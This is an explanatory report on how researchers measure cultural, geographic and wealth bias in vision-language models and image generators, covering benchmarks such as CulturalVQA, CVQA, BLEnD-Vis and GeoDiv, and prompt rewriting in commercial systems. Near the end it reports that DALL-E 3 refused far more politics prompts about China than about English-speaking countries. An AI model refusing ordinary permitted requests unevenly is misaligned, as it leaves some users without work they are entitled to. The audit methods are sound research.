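Offensive labels are stronger evidence of bias. "Jail cell" and "burial chamber" are wrong for any family's home. Greene and colleagues cite scholars who argue that "slum" has no agreed definition and marginalises people in poverty. A simpler objection to "slum" is that the classifiers' task was to name the type of room, so the correct label for a bathroom in a slum is still "bathroom".

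A further check is to ask people to rate how clean and well maintained each home looks, and then fit

$$s_i=\alpha+\beta\log(\text{income}_i)+\gamma\,\text{rating}_i$$

If $\beta$ falls to about zero once the ratings are included, CLIP's score reflects the visible conditions that people rated. If $\beta$ stays clearly positive, CLIP favours richer homes even when raters see them as no better kept. The raters should include people from poor homes, or the ratings could contain the same prejudice as the model.

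An association can also be partly accurate but exaggerated. Wolfe and Caliskan used CLIP to rank faces by how well they matched "someone who lives in" each US state. The racial mix of the top matches followed census figures closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.74, but CLIP generally returned too many Asian and Black faces and too few white ones.

### From an association to a decision

An association in the embeddings matters less if it never affects what a deployed system does. The evidence for such effects varies with how the system uses the embeddings.

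Search tools use embeddings directly. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* measured whether faces that lay closer to negative words also retrieved more negative text, and ran similar tests in the other direction. Across 114 analyses of three models, the average rank correlation between association and search results was 0.83. Some correlation is inevitable because the same cosine similarities determine both. However, its strength varied between groups and was as low as 0.51 in one bias test, which the paper presents as evidence that the link is not automatic.

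The link could be much weaker in systems that reason about other evidence before deciding. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight language models on Chilean surnames, some of which signal elite status. When forced to guess, seven of the eight gave elite surnames a significantly higher chance of high status than common ones. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the difference was 62 percentage points. The models then scored applicants with identical qualifications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Elite surnames changed the scores negligibly in five models, including Gemini, and gave no consistent advantage in the other three.

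Across eight models, the correlation between the strength of a model's association and its effect on decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this result is weak evidence either way. The near-zero effects in models with strong associations are better evidence that a model can contain a stereotyped association without it affecting decisions. But the test used prompts instead of embeddings and included no images.

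Chat models may show more social class bias when they see images of people than when they read descriptions. In *Edu-MMBias*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated images of students who differed in social class and other traits, and had chat models choose between equally qualified candidates. They scored bias from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. GPT-4o's score for social class was 0.063 away from neutral when it read descriptions of the students, which wasn't significant, and 0.154 away when it saw images.

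However, most models favoured students from poorer backgrounds, the opposite of the bias Greene and colleagues found in CLIP. Li and colleagues also found biased decisions in models whose association scores were close to neutral, so a neutral score doesn't show that a chat model's decisions are unbiased.

Conversely, a chat model that gives neutral answers may contain biased embeddings. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), a study of gender bias, points out that image search, content ranking and hiring tools can use such embeddings directly, without generating a text answer. Safety training that only changes a model's answers wouldn't protect those tools.

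Nobody seems to have traced the association from CLIP's embeddings to a decision about a home. Greene and colleagues warn that biased scene recognition could distort automated house valuations, but they didn't test a valuation tool. An auditor could test one by comparing its estimates with sale prices, which would also reflect legitimate reasons for a low valuation, such as a shabby kitchen. If the tool undervalued homes in poor areas more than homes in rich ones, and the difference disappeared when the auditor removed the photographs, the photographs would be the likely cause.

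## Testing what chat models know about images from different cultures

When a chat model answers a question about a picture wrongly, it may have failed to recognise what the picture shows, or it may lack the knowledge the question asks for. For example, the CulturalVQA test includes a picture of performers and asks which Turkish city they come from. To answer correctly (Konya), a model must recognise the kind of performance and know where it began.

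### Two places where bias can enter

In the most common design, different parts of the model do these two jobs. The image encoder divides the picture into small patches and produces a vector $z_i$ for each. A connector $C$ converts these vectors into the format in which the language model represents words. The language model reads the converted vectors together with the question $q$, then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

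$$h_i=C(z_i),\qquad P(y\mid\text{image},q)=\prod_t P(y_t\mid h_1,\dots,h_n,q,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. If the encoder produces almost the same vectors for an Ethiopian coffee pot and a vase, the language model can't distinguish them, even if its training text covered Ethiopian coffee in depth. A perfect encoder doesn't help either if that text contained little about Ethiopia.

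To find out which part is at fault, an auditor can ask the model to name the thing in the picture, then ask the cultural question in text with the name supplied:

| Names the thing in the picture | Answers in text when given the name | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Encoder or connector |
| Yes | No | Language model's knowledge |
| No | No | Both |
| Yes | Yes, but fails when shown the picture | Linking the picture to the knowledge |

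*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison. Recent models scored 8 to 28 points lower on encyclopaedic questions about pictures than on text-only ones, and GPT-5.2 had the largest drop. GPT-5.2 recognised 41.0% of the concepts it could describe in text and 18.8% of those it couldn't. The paper describes the two abilities as largely separate because their correlation was only 0.18. But this kind of correlation is also low when most concepts fall into one group, and GPT-5.2 was still more than twice as likely to recognise a concept it could describe as one it couldn't.

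### How researchers write and score the questions

Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024) built CulturalVQA, described in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, using pictures from web pages about each country's culture. They asked people from that culture to write questions that would be easy for locals but hard for outsiders. Annotators then wrote one to five short answers to each question.

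The team had first used CLIP to discard pictures that seemed culturally irrelevant. They saw little risk of Western bias because the whole collection was about culture. But CLIP's recognition gap could have led it to discard pictures of unfamiliar-looking objects, which chat models might also find hardest. Having local people do all the filtering would be safer.

One test image shows coral beads, and the question is what they are a sign of in Nigerian culture. The annotators' answer was royalty. GPT-4o, the best model in the test, answered "Coral Beads". It recognised the object but didn't give its meaning, so the error probably didn't come from the image encoder.

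Because models answer in their own words, the team used GPT-4 to compare each answer with the annotators' answers. GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 79% of GPT-4o's answers and 73% of Gemini's, so its judgments are fairly noisy. They can also be too strict. When asked what kind of glass Turkish people use for the drink in a picture, GPT-4o answered "tulip glass" instead of "slim-waisted glass". Awal and colleagues count this as confusion with a beer glass, but English speakers often describe Turkish tea glasses as tulip-shaped.

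GPT-4o averaged 61%, with its lowest scores on Nigeria (43%) and Rwanda (46%) and its highest on Brazil (76%) and Canada (72%). (*Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* attributes these results to GPT-4V and gives 72% as the maximum.) Western countries did not always score higher than others. The United States (67%) scored below India (70%), and Germany (62%) scored below China (65%). Germany's published scores are all multiples of 1/39, which suggests that it had only 39 questions and therefore a margin of error of about 15 points.

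Local people don't always agree on the answers. When Awal and colleagues scored each annotator's answer against the others', the average was 56% for Rwanda, 62% for Nigeria and over 80% for Iran. GPT-4o scored higher on Iran (57%) than on Rwanda (46%), but it was more than 20 points behind local people in Iran and only about 10 behind in Rwanda. An auditor should report the local annotators' score alongside the model's, because a low model score may partly reflect questions with no single agreed answer.

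Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *CVQA*, avoided the need for a judge by using multiple choice. Their 10,374 questions cover 30 countries, and each exists in English and a local language. They encouraged annotators to use their own photographs, which models are less likely to have seen in training. Each question has four options, so guessing alone scores 25%. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy $a$ gives

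$$k=\frac{a-0.25}{0.75}$$

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 75.4% in English, which corresponds to answering about 67% of the questions correctly without guessing. LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, scored 27.6% on questions in Mongolian, which corresponds to 3.5% without guessing. These adjusted figures are too high if a model can rule out some of the wrong options.

### The same fact in words and pictures

*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests each cultural fact with three kinds of question. The first might ask which food people in a region eat on some occasion. The second names the food and asks for the region. The third replaces the food's name with a picture and the words "this food". The test has 21,782 questions of each kind, covering 16 regions.

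Twelve models averaged 54% on the first version, 52% on the second and 70% on the third. On the picture version, they averaged 82% for China and 81% for both the United States and the United Kingdom, but 57% for Assam in India, 55% for North Korea and 53% for Algeria.

GPT-4o answered 63% of the second version correctly and 92% of the picture version, but only 61% of the facts in both. Tan and colleagues see such results as a sign that models integrate text and images poorly. But a model can't get both versions right more often than it gets the harder one right. When GPT-4o was right in text, it was also right about the picture 96% of the time:

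$$\frac{60.83}{63.36}\approx0.96$$

It also got the picture right in 85% of the cases where it got the text wrong, so the pictures must contain clues to the region that the names don't. The team made the pictures with an image generator and told it which region to depict, so it may have added typical tableware or scenery. However, accuracy differed by only 1.7% when the team used real photographs instead, so those probably contain similar clues.

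This may also explain why pictures raised scores here but lowered them in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*. A model can guess where a dish comes from using the table around it, but it must know what the dish is to answer most other questions about it.

### What newer models score

Few tests of recent models give results by country. *ValueGround* (2026) tests whether models can match a country's values to the right picture in a pair. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 70.2%. Average accuracy across all the models was 68.8% for the United States, 68.3% for Germany and 68.2% for Great Britain, but 58.9% for India, 58.4% for Turkey and 58.1% for Mexico. Guessing between two pictures would presumably score 50%, so the models beat chance by about 19 percentage points for the United States and 8 for Mexico.

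*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests models on social norms in 16 countries, using pairs of pictures that differ in one detail. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either four fish or three. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death. The model must label each picture as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral, and it gets credit only if both labels are right. Random guessing would succeed 11% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 22.7%. Models did worst on countries in the Global South, including India, Indonesia and Kenya.

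When Yerukola and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions, GPT-5.2's score doubled to 45.3%. The model still failed on most pairs, so they conclude that reasoning about norms is a bigger obstacle than seeing. That seems right, although the experiment may underestimate the reasoning problem, because a description that mentions four fish has already picked out the detail that matters.

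Models released since then may do better. *PUMA* (2026), a test about Poland, includes Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. It scored 85 out of 100 on pictures of geography and the environment, 76 on history and culture, and 62 on contemporary life. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62, 62 and 36. But because *PUMA* covers only Poland, it can't show whether the gap between countries has narrowed.

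### The language model as a source of bias

In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) tested whether the language model contributes to Western bias. They split three tasks into Western and East Asian halves and measured bias as

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\text{accuracy on the Western half}}{\text{accuracy on the East Asian half}}$$

A bias of 1 means equal accuracy, and a bias of 2 means the model is right twice as often on the Western half.

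The first task was to name household objects in Dollar Street photos. The second was to answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. Its Western half came mostly from A-OKVQA, an older set written by English speakers, and its East Asian half came from CVQA. The third was to say which of eight emotions a painting evokes. Both halves of this task used the same paintings, but the answers counted as correct came from English-speaking annotators in one half and Chinese-speaking annotators in the other.

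More than 90% of the results for six existing models showed a Western bias. Asking in Chinese instead of English reduced the bias in only 15 of 30 comparisons. These models differed in many ways, so Ananthram and colleagues built their own to isolate the cause.

They attached the same CLIP encoder to two language models of equal size, Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, each trained on about two trillion tokens of text. Llama 2's text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese, while Baichuan 2's was a balanced mix of both. They then trained each combination on the same pictures, with captions in English, Chinese or both. The table shows accuracy on the Western and East Asian halves, with the bias in brackets. For the first two tasks, it covers only English-speaking countries and China.

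| Task | Language of question | Llama 2 | Baichuan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects | English | 81.2% / 72.1% (1.13) | 75.7% / 70.5% (1.07) |
| Household objects | Chinese | 60.8% / 52.9% (1.15) | 69.7% / 58.5% (1.19) |
| Questions about pictures | English | 64.4% / 43.4% (1.48) | 62.0% / 42.8% (1.45) |
| Questions about pictures | Chinese | 51.0% / 34.1% (1.50) | 55.5% / 47.6% (1.17) |
| Emotions in paintings | English | 29.2% / 13.3% (2.20) | 29.1% / 14.7% (1.98) |
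| Emotions in paintings | Chinese | 23.3% / 12.8% (1.82) | 36.7% / 31.8% (1.16) |

When Ananthram and colleagues asked in Chinese about the pictures, the bias was 1.50 with Llama 2 and 1.17 with Baichuan 2. Both models had the same image encoder and were given the same pictures, so the difference must come from the language model. For paintings, Baichuan 2 reduced the bias in both languages. They conclude that the language model's text training is one source of the Western advantage.

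The evidence is strongest for paintings. For questions about pictures, the reduction in Chinese was only just significant ($p$ = 0.044), and it wasn't significant when the team included more countries ($p$ = 0.218). For household objects, changing the language model made no significant difference. This fits the idea that the encoder matters most for recognising objects such as stoves, and the language model for questions about what people think or do.

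The language of the question also affected bias, but mainly for Baichuan 2, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text. On questions about pictures, switching from English to Chinese lowered its bias ratio from 1.45 to 1.17 and left Llama 2's almost unchanged. However, about half of that reduction came from Baichuan 2 doing worse on the Western pictures, which can't be seen from the ratio alone.

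To see why Llama 2 benefited less, the team converted the models' internal states into the nearest words. When Llama 2 answered in Chinese, its final layer produced about 51,000 English words and 135 Chinese ones, compared with about 22,000 and 13,000 for Baichuan 2. Adding Chinese captions to the image training did not make up for a lack of training on Chinese text.

The experiment has two main weaknesses. First, the Western and East Asian questions come from different sources, and those from CVQA may be harder. This makes the absolute bias figures unreliable, but not the comparison between models, which answered the same questions. Second, Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 differ in more than their mix of languages. Their developers tuned them on different human preferences and haven't published full details of the training text. Repeating the experiment with several pairs of language models would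 help.

BLEnD-Vis provides some independent support. Training four models on its text questions raised their accuracy on its picture questions by 4 to 40 points, though part of the gain may come from learning the question format.

Newer models don't necessarily do worse in languages other than English. GPT-4o scored about the same on CVQA in English and local languages, and the models tested in *ChinaHeritaQA* (2026) consistently did better on questions about Chinese heritage sites when asked in Chinese. Auditors should test in both English and the local language, because an English-only audit could underestimate a model's ability.

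### Misleading backgrounds and default guesses

A model may also answer correctly for the wrong reason. In *World in a Frame*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) removed the backgrounds from pictures of 247 foods from 30 countries. They then used image-editing models to add a second food, a street or landmark from some part of the world, or both. They asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to name the original food and its country.

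The additions lowered accuracy by 1 to 8 points in naming the food and 1 to 14 points in naming its country. Backgrounds did more harm than second foods. On average, 15% of answers changed to the added item's country and another 12% to a different country on the same continent. For Gemini, adding neutral objects, such as scissors and a teddy bear, generally did no more harm than adding cultural items and often did less, so clutter alone doesn't explain the drop.

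A small test with 100 real photographs had similar results. Models did best when a food appeared beside another from the same culture, worse when it appeared alone, and worst beside a food from a different culture. Using the surroundings is sensible because food and setting usually match in everyday life, but it means that ordinary test pictures can exaggerate how well a model recognizes the food itself. An auditor can check for this by putting the food on a plain white background and asking the model again.

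Guessing where a photograph was taken is a more direct test of geographical knowledge. *From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,152 street scenes from 123 countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 92.4% of them, o3 for 88.7% and the smallest Llama model for 66.7%. All the models were highly accurate for the United States, Australia and Western Europe, and less accurate for many other places. Li and colleagues suggest that the models saw more training data from the places where they did well, but they didn't test this.

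Default guesses could also produce this pattern. A model that answered "United States" every time would be 100% accurate on pictures of American streets. To rule this out, an auditor should also report how often the model is right when it answers "United States".

Other tests also show signs of such guessing. In the text versions of BLEnD-Vis, when models had to name the region instead of the food or custom, average accuracy rose from 65% to 77% for the United States but fell from 49% to 35% for North Korea. When models in *World in a Frame* misplaced a food, they often chose India, China or the United States.

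### Questions that don't need the picture

Some questions can be answered without the image. For example, one question in CulturalVQA is about what instrument a woman is using to prepare Ethiopian coffee. A language model can answer "jebena" without the picture if it has learned that this is the pot used to make Ethiopian coffee.

Awal and colleagues checked for this by giving GPT-4 the questions without pictures. They also tried adding the country's name, or the names of things Google Lens found in the picture. GPT-4 was still far less accurate than with the pictures, so most of the questions do require them. But the Google Lens names worked exceptionally well for Brazil, which suggests that its questions were easier. This may be why GPT-4o scored higher on Brazil than on the United States.

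Multiple-choice options can give away answers too. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* tests models on what people in pictures feel, believe or intend. The best model scored 93.88%, but the paper warns that models may have preferred pleasant descriptions to negative ones without relying on the picture.

To check whether a model relies on the pictures, the auditor should run every question again with no picture, and once more with an unrelated one. The baseline for each country is the model's score without a picture, not the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If a model scores 70% on two countries with pictures, but 60% on one and 30% on the other without them, the pictures added 10 points for the first and 40 for the second. The auditor should also rewrite the wrong options so that they sound as pleasant as the right one.

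### Famous foods and festivals

Food accounts for 37% of CulturalVQA's questions, and the pictures come from English-language websites. In total, 80% of the answers contain at least one word that appears in the title of an English Wikipedia article. Such a test favours things that foreigners have written about. Claude Fable 5's lower score on contemporary life in Poland suggests that ordinary things may be harder than famous ones, even for a strong model.

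Tests differ on which parts of culture are hardest for models. In CulturalVQA, GPT-4o scored higher on rituals (about 63%) than on clothing (about 55%). Bhandari reports the opposite tendency in GIMMICK, a 2025 test of 31 models, where models did better on food and other tangible things than on rituals. The choice of questions probably affects scores more than the category does.

An auditor can measure fame by counting how often each answer appears in a large collection of web text. Comparing countries only on answers that are about equally common would show whether fame alone explains a gap. Asking local people for photographs of things they used that week would also help, since few of those things are likely to be famous abroad.

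### One country, many cultures

BLEnD-Vis has separate questions for Indonesia and for West Java, one of its provinces. On the picture version, models averaged 73% for Indonesia and 59% for West Java. Some of this gap may be due to models knowing the country but not the province. Still, an auditor who saw only the national score would miss the weaker result for West Java.

Awal and colleagues suggest that differences between groups within Nigeria and Rwanda partly explain why annotators there often disagreed. If the annotators mostly come from one group, the test may mark another group's correct answer as wrong. An auditor should therefore record each annotator's region, language and ethnic group, and accept any answer that is standard in at least one group.

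CVQA allows some comparisons within countries. For Indonesia, for example, it has separate question sets in Indonesian, Javanese and Minangkabau. Each set has at least 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of up to 7 points. A gap of 5 points between two of these sets could easily be due to chance.

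## Testing how image generators depict countries and wealth

Image generators produce a different picture each time they receive the same prompt, so auditors have to judge sets of pictures. One audit uses prompts that name no country, such as "a house", to find out which country the results most resemble. A second uses prompts such as "a house in Nigeria" to compare how the generator draws different countries. A generator that can draw the full variety of Nigerian houses might still draw an American suburban house whenever the prompt names no country.

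### When the prompt names no country

To find a generator's default, an auditor can run each prompt without a country and then again with each country added. If $e(p)$ is the embedding of the result for prompt $p$, and $e(p,c)$ that of the result when the prompt names country $c$, the distance between them is

$$d(p,c)=1-\cos\big(e(p),\,e(p,c)\big)$$

The country with the smallest average distance is closest to the default.

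Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, applied this measure to WORLDVIEW, their set of prompts for everyday scenes. In one experiment, they gave about 270 of the prompts to two open generators, had a chat model describe each picture, and compared the embeddings of the descriptions. The table shows the median distances:

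| Generator | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux 2 Dev | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| SDXL Lightning | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

All the prompts were in English, so differences in language can't explain the order. But the United States is only the nearest of four countries, and many pictures, such as a chair against a plain wall, could come from anywhere. Two pictures from the same prompt also differ, so an auditor should run the no-country prompts twice and use the distance between the two runs as a baseline.

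Even generated pictures of the United States represent only part of the country. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) compared the pictures two generators made for "USA" with those they made for individual states and state capitals. The "USA" pictures resembled those of heavily urban places and differed most from those of deserts, tropical landscapes and remote areas.

A prompt's language can hint at a country without naming one. Someone who asks in Chinese for a street scene arguably expects a Chinese street. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the developers' report on an open generator, says that the generator tended to draw Western faces, buildings and clothes even when prompted in Chinese, despite fine-tuning on a large Chinese dataset. In the report's example, an elderly scavenger on a street with a rubbish bin and traffic lights, two pictures come from an English prompt and two from a Chinese one, and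 both pairs look mostly Western.

The developers blame the Western pictures that dominated the first stage of training, and argue that later tuning has only a superficial effect. That is plausible, but they give no counts of these pictures and didn't test the explanation by changing the first stage. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023) cites earlier generators that reflected Japanese culture better after tuning on Japanese data, so tuning can probably help without removing the Western default.

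*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found a similar default in four Chinese generators, which drew too many white faces in response to neutral prompts in both English and Chinese. Switching from English to Chinese raised the share of Asian faces only slightly in three of them. In the fourth, Kolors, the switch cut the share of female faces from about 50% to about 0%, which an English-only audit would have missed.

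### GeoDiv: ten things in sixteen countries

*GeoDiv* ran the second kind of audit, using the prompt "a photo of a [thing] in [country]" for ten things: a backyard, bag, car, chair, cooking pot, dog, house, plate of food, shopfront and stove. Four generators each made 250 pictures for each of the 160 combinations of thing and country, or 160,000 pictures in total. The scores settled after about 100 pictures per combination, so a smaller audit would have been enough.

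Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chat model, then evaluated the pictures. For the socio-economic index, it rated affluence from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxury) and the upkeep of the main object from 1 (severely damaged) to 5 (excellent). For the visual diversity index, it answered multiple-choice questions about the object, such as whether a roof was flat or sloped, and about the background, such as the type of road. Language models had generated these questions and the answer options. Gemini first checked whether each feature was visible, and it could answer "none of the above".

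If a question has $K$ possible answers and a share $p_k$ of the pictures get answer $k$, the diversity score is

$$D=\frac{\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\right)-1}{K-1}$$

The exponential gives the effective number of different answers. $D$ is 0 if every picture gets the same answer and 1 if the pictures are spread evenly over all the answers. If half of a country's houses get an affluence rating of 2 and the other half a rating of 3, the effective number is 2 and $D$ = (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25. The average affluence score of 0.36 corresponds to an effective number of about 2.4 out of five levels.

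$D$ doesn't depend on which answers occur, so houses split between 1 and 2 for affluence get the same score as houses split between 4 and 5. The team therefore also reported average ratings. India, Nigeria and Colombia had the lowest, averaging 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for upkeep. Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53 and 4.30. The backgrounds fit this pattern, with a dirt or gravel road in 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria and a paved one in 85% of those in the United States.

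The newer generators produced less diverse images. Averaged over affluence, upkeep, objects and backgrounds, the diversity score fell from 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.37 for version 3 and 0.35 for version 3.5. Version 3.5 depicted 99% of Egyptian houses as stone. FLUX.1, from another developer, scored lowest at 0.32. All four generators date from 2022 to 2024, so these results can't show whether the decline has continued.

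FLUX.1 generated more affluent and better-kept Nigerian houses than Stable Diffusion 2.1, averaging 4.15 for affluence and 4.99 for upkeep, compared with 1.74 and 2.02. But it generated much the same multi-storey house, with a porch and a neat lawn, for Nigeria, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. An auditor who looked only at the gap between rich and poor countries would miss this and might conclude that FLUX.1 had largely solved the problem.

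FLUX.1 ranked last because the upkeep in its images varied so little, with a diversity score of only 0.15. Its objects and backgrounds varied slightly more (0.42 and 0.32) than those of Stable Diffusion 3.5 (0.40 and 0.28).

The team also scored the real photographs in GeoDE. These were more varied than the generated pictures in objects (0.60 against 0.44), backgrounds (0.42 against 0.31) and upkeep (0.61 against 0.34). They were only slightly more varied in affluence, perhaps because the poorest households were unlikely to contribute to GeoDE.

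The settings also differed, with about 93% of GeoDE's stoves indoors compared with 16% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's. The words "in Nigeria" may encourage a generator to draw a landscape, and a stove standing on bare ground looks poor, so the prompt's wording could explain some of the low affluence ratings. An auditor could test this by asking for "a stove in a kitchen in Nigeria". Even a small rewording, from "a photo of a [thing] in [country]" to "a [thing] located in [country]", considerably changed the order of FLUX.1's diversity scores (a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original order).

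The generators can draw a wider range of scenes than they do by default. When the team asked three of them for Indian scenes at specified levels of affluence, their diversity scores, based on ratings by people from India, rose from 0.52–0.62 to 0.87–0.94.

### Checking the judge against people

A chat model that judges pictures may be biased itself. If it rated a Nigerian house lower than an equally comfortable Spanish one, auditors would mistake its bias for the generator's.

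*GeoDiv* compared Gemini with people in two ways. For objects and backgrounds, three people answered each of 240 questions about pictures, and Gemini matched the majority 86% of the time. For affluence and upkeep, people from 14 of the 16 countries each rated 40 pictures of their own country, with three raters per picture. The average rank correlation between Gemini's ratings and theirs was 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for upkeep. The raters' correlation with one another was 0.61, so Gemini did about as well as one could expect.

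But the team couldn't find raters from Turkey or Nigeria, and Nigeria is one of the three countries that came out poorest. Agreement also varied between countries. Agreement on affluence was 0.89 in India and 0.88 in Colombia, which supports those two results, but agreement on upkeep in the United Kingdom was only 0.37.

A more serious problem is that a correlation within one country only tests whether the judge ranks that country's pictures correctly. If Gemini rated every Indian picture exactly one point lower than Indian raters did, the correlation would be perfect, but India would look one point poorer than it should. One point matters here because the affluence gap between the three poorest-looking countries and the three richest-looking ones is only 1.22 points. To rule out such an error, an auditor should compare the judge's average rating with the human average in each country. Some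 people should also rate pictures from every country, because raters in India and Japan may disagree about what counts as affluent. The judge's instructions shouldn't name the country.

The scales and questions also have faults. The lowest affluence level, as defined for the human raters, includes decay, disrepair and dirt, so it overlaps with upkeep. Gemini still sometimes separated the two, for example by giving a Nigerian clay pot on muddy ground 1 for affluence and 4 for upkeep. The answer choices for cooktops include gas burners, electric coils and flat glass or ceramic, but not wood or charcoal. More than 93% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's Egyptian stoves fell under "others", which hides any variety among them.

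Using a different model as the judge is a useful check. Diversity scores from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, correlated with Gemini's at about 0.83 on average. This agreement isn't sufficient, because the two models could share a bias.

### Income words and skin tone

Prompts can mention wealth without naming a country. In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, a workshop paper at the 2026 EACL computational linguistics conference, Maurya, Shukla and Panat asked three commercial generators for ID-card portraits of people in 210 occupations, "from a high income family" or from a low-income one. Half the prompts also asked for a plain background, a neutral expression and no makeup. GPT-5 mini, a chat model, rated skin tone in 2,515 usable portraits from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

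| Generator | High income | Low income | Difference | Effect size $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Image mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.61 | 1.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

All three generators drew darker skin for people from low-income families. Still, 96% of the high-income portraits and 69% of the low-income ones had skin tones in the lighter half of the scale.

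On photographs with known skin-tone labels, GPT-5 mini was wrong by 0.93 points on average, compared with 1.46 for 60 volunteers. Random errors of that size largely cancel out over 420 portraits per group, but a systematic error would not, for example if GPT-5 mini rated the same face as darker above a worn shirt. The plain-background prompts reduced the gap only slightly (from 1.69 to 1.52 for GPT-5 Image mini), and chance could explain the reduction, so backgrounds are unlikely to be the main cause. Clothes and lighting could still contribute. An auditor could rule out clothes by cropping the portraits to patches of skin before rating them.

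### When the system rewrites the prompt

Many commercial systems use a language model to expand or translate the user's prompt before passing it to the image generator. Users typically can't switch this off, and the systems' web pages don't show the rewritten prompt. A stereotype in an image could therefore come from either the language model or the generator.

Urman and colleagues built WORLDVIEW to separate the two. They started with 280 English prompts on 14 topics, from housing to policing. They then made 31 versions of each prompt, one for each pairing of place and language, by naming the place and translating the prompt where necessary. With the originals, this gave 8,960 prompts (280 + 280 × 31) in 15 languages. Between January 2025 and April 2026, they sent all the prompts to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image 1.5 and Google's Imagen 4, and saved the rewritten versions of the prompts.

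When the prompt was "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL-E 3's rewriter added the Sydney Opera House and a koala. For a person doing sports in Egypt, it put the pyramids in the background.

The team first measured how far each place's rewritten prompts were from those that named no place. The United States was closest in all three systems, at distances of 0.21 to 0.31. Finland, prompted in Finnish, was generally furthest, at up to 0.47.

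They then measured "flattening", the use of a few characteristic words whatever the topic. They counted a word as distinctive of a place if the rewriter added it much more often for that place than for others. The score averages the share of added vocabulary that is distinctive and the share of prompts that contain at least one of the ten most distinctive words. Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. At least one of their top ten words, which included "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared in 77% to 96% of prompts, even those about politics or advertising.

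Flattening therefore affects rich European countries as well as poor ones, but the stereotypes imply different things about wealth. Images of Switzerland show chalets and chocolate. *Culture in Action* (2025), a study of how generators draw social activities, found that the most exaggerated details in pictures of Brazilians eating or celebrating included favelas, while those in pictures of French celebrations were café terraces, chateaux and the Eiffel Tower.

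These results don't show that rewriting causes stereotyped pictures, because a generator might add pyramids to Egypt anyway. To test this, Urman and colleagues gave SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, which don't rewrite prompts, both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten ones. They kept all other settings the same and used only the English prompts for four countries. The table shows how often certain words appeared in a chat model's descriptions of the pictures:

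| Word | Country | Generator | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "union" (as in the Union Jack) | United Kingdom | Flux | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| "decker" (as in double-decker) | United Kingdom | SDXL | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| "desert" | Australia | Flux | 0% | 14.3% |
| "kurta" (a long shirt) | India | Flux | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| "unpaved" | India | SDXL | 6.7% | 0% |

Only the prompt changed, so the rewriting must have caused these differences. In the last row, the rewriting removed a sign of poverty. India was a partial exception because the generators drew bindis, dhotis and curry even from the original prompts.

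The distance between the pictures and the no-country default is weaker evidence. In Flux, this distance increased for all four countries, but it increased most for the United States, whose flattening score barely changed. The extra detail in rewritten prompts, whether stereotyped or not, probably caused some of the increase.

The experiment also used a rewriter the researchers chose, the small model GPT-5.4 nano, and open generators instead of the commercial ones. In the commercial systems, 33% to 46% of the words distinctive of a country's pictures were also distinctive of its rewritten prompts. That fits the same explanation but doesn't prove it.

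Auditors of commercial systems should save the rewritten prompts whenever they can. One team had planned to include xAI's generator in its audit, but the company stopped providing rewritten prompts around March 2026. Auditors should also count refusals, because an audit of only the finished images would miss them. DALL-E 3, for example, refused 72% of the politics prompts about China but fewer than 17% of those about English-speaking countries.

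### Deciding what a correct picture would show

One possible standard is what a country is like today. By that standard, showing 77% of Nigerian cars on dirt or gravel roads is a bias only if the true share is lower. An auditor would have to check this against road surveys or a representative set of photographs. The comparison should use the whole distribution, not just the average. If a generator always drew a country's most typical house, each picture would be realistic, but together they would suggest that everyone there lives the same way. A drawback is that most pictures of a poor country would still look poor, even when the user only wanted a car.

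*GeoDiv* treats showing the full range of conditions as the ideal, to promote inclusivity. A perfect affluence score requires each country's pictures to be split equally among five levels, so pictures of Japan would show impoverished houses as often as pictures of Nigeria. The score is therefore useful for detecting uniformity but a poor target for developers.

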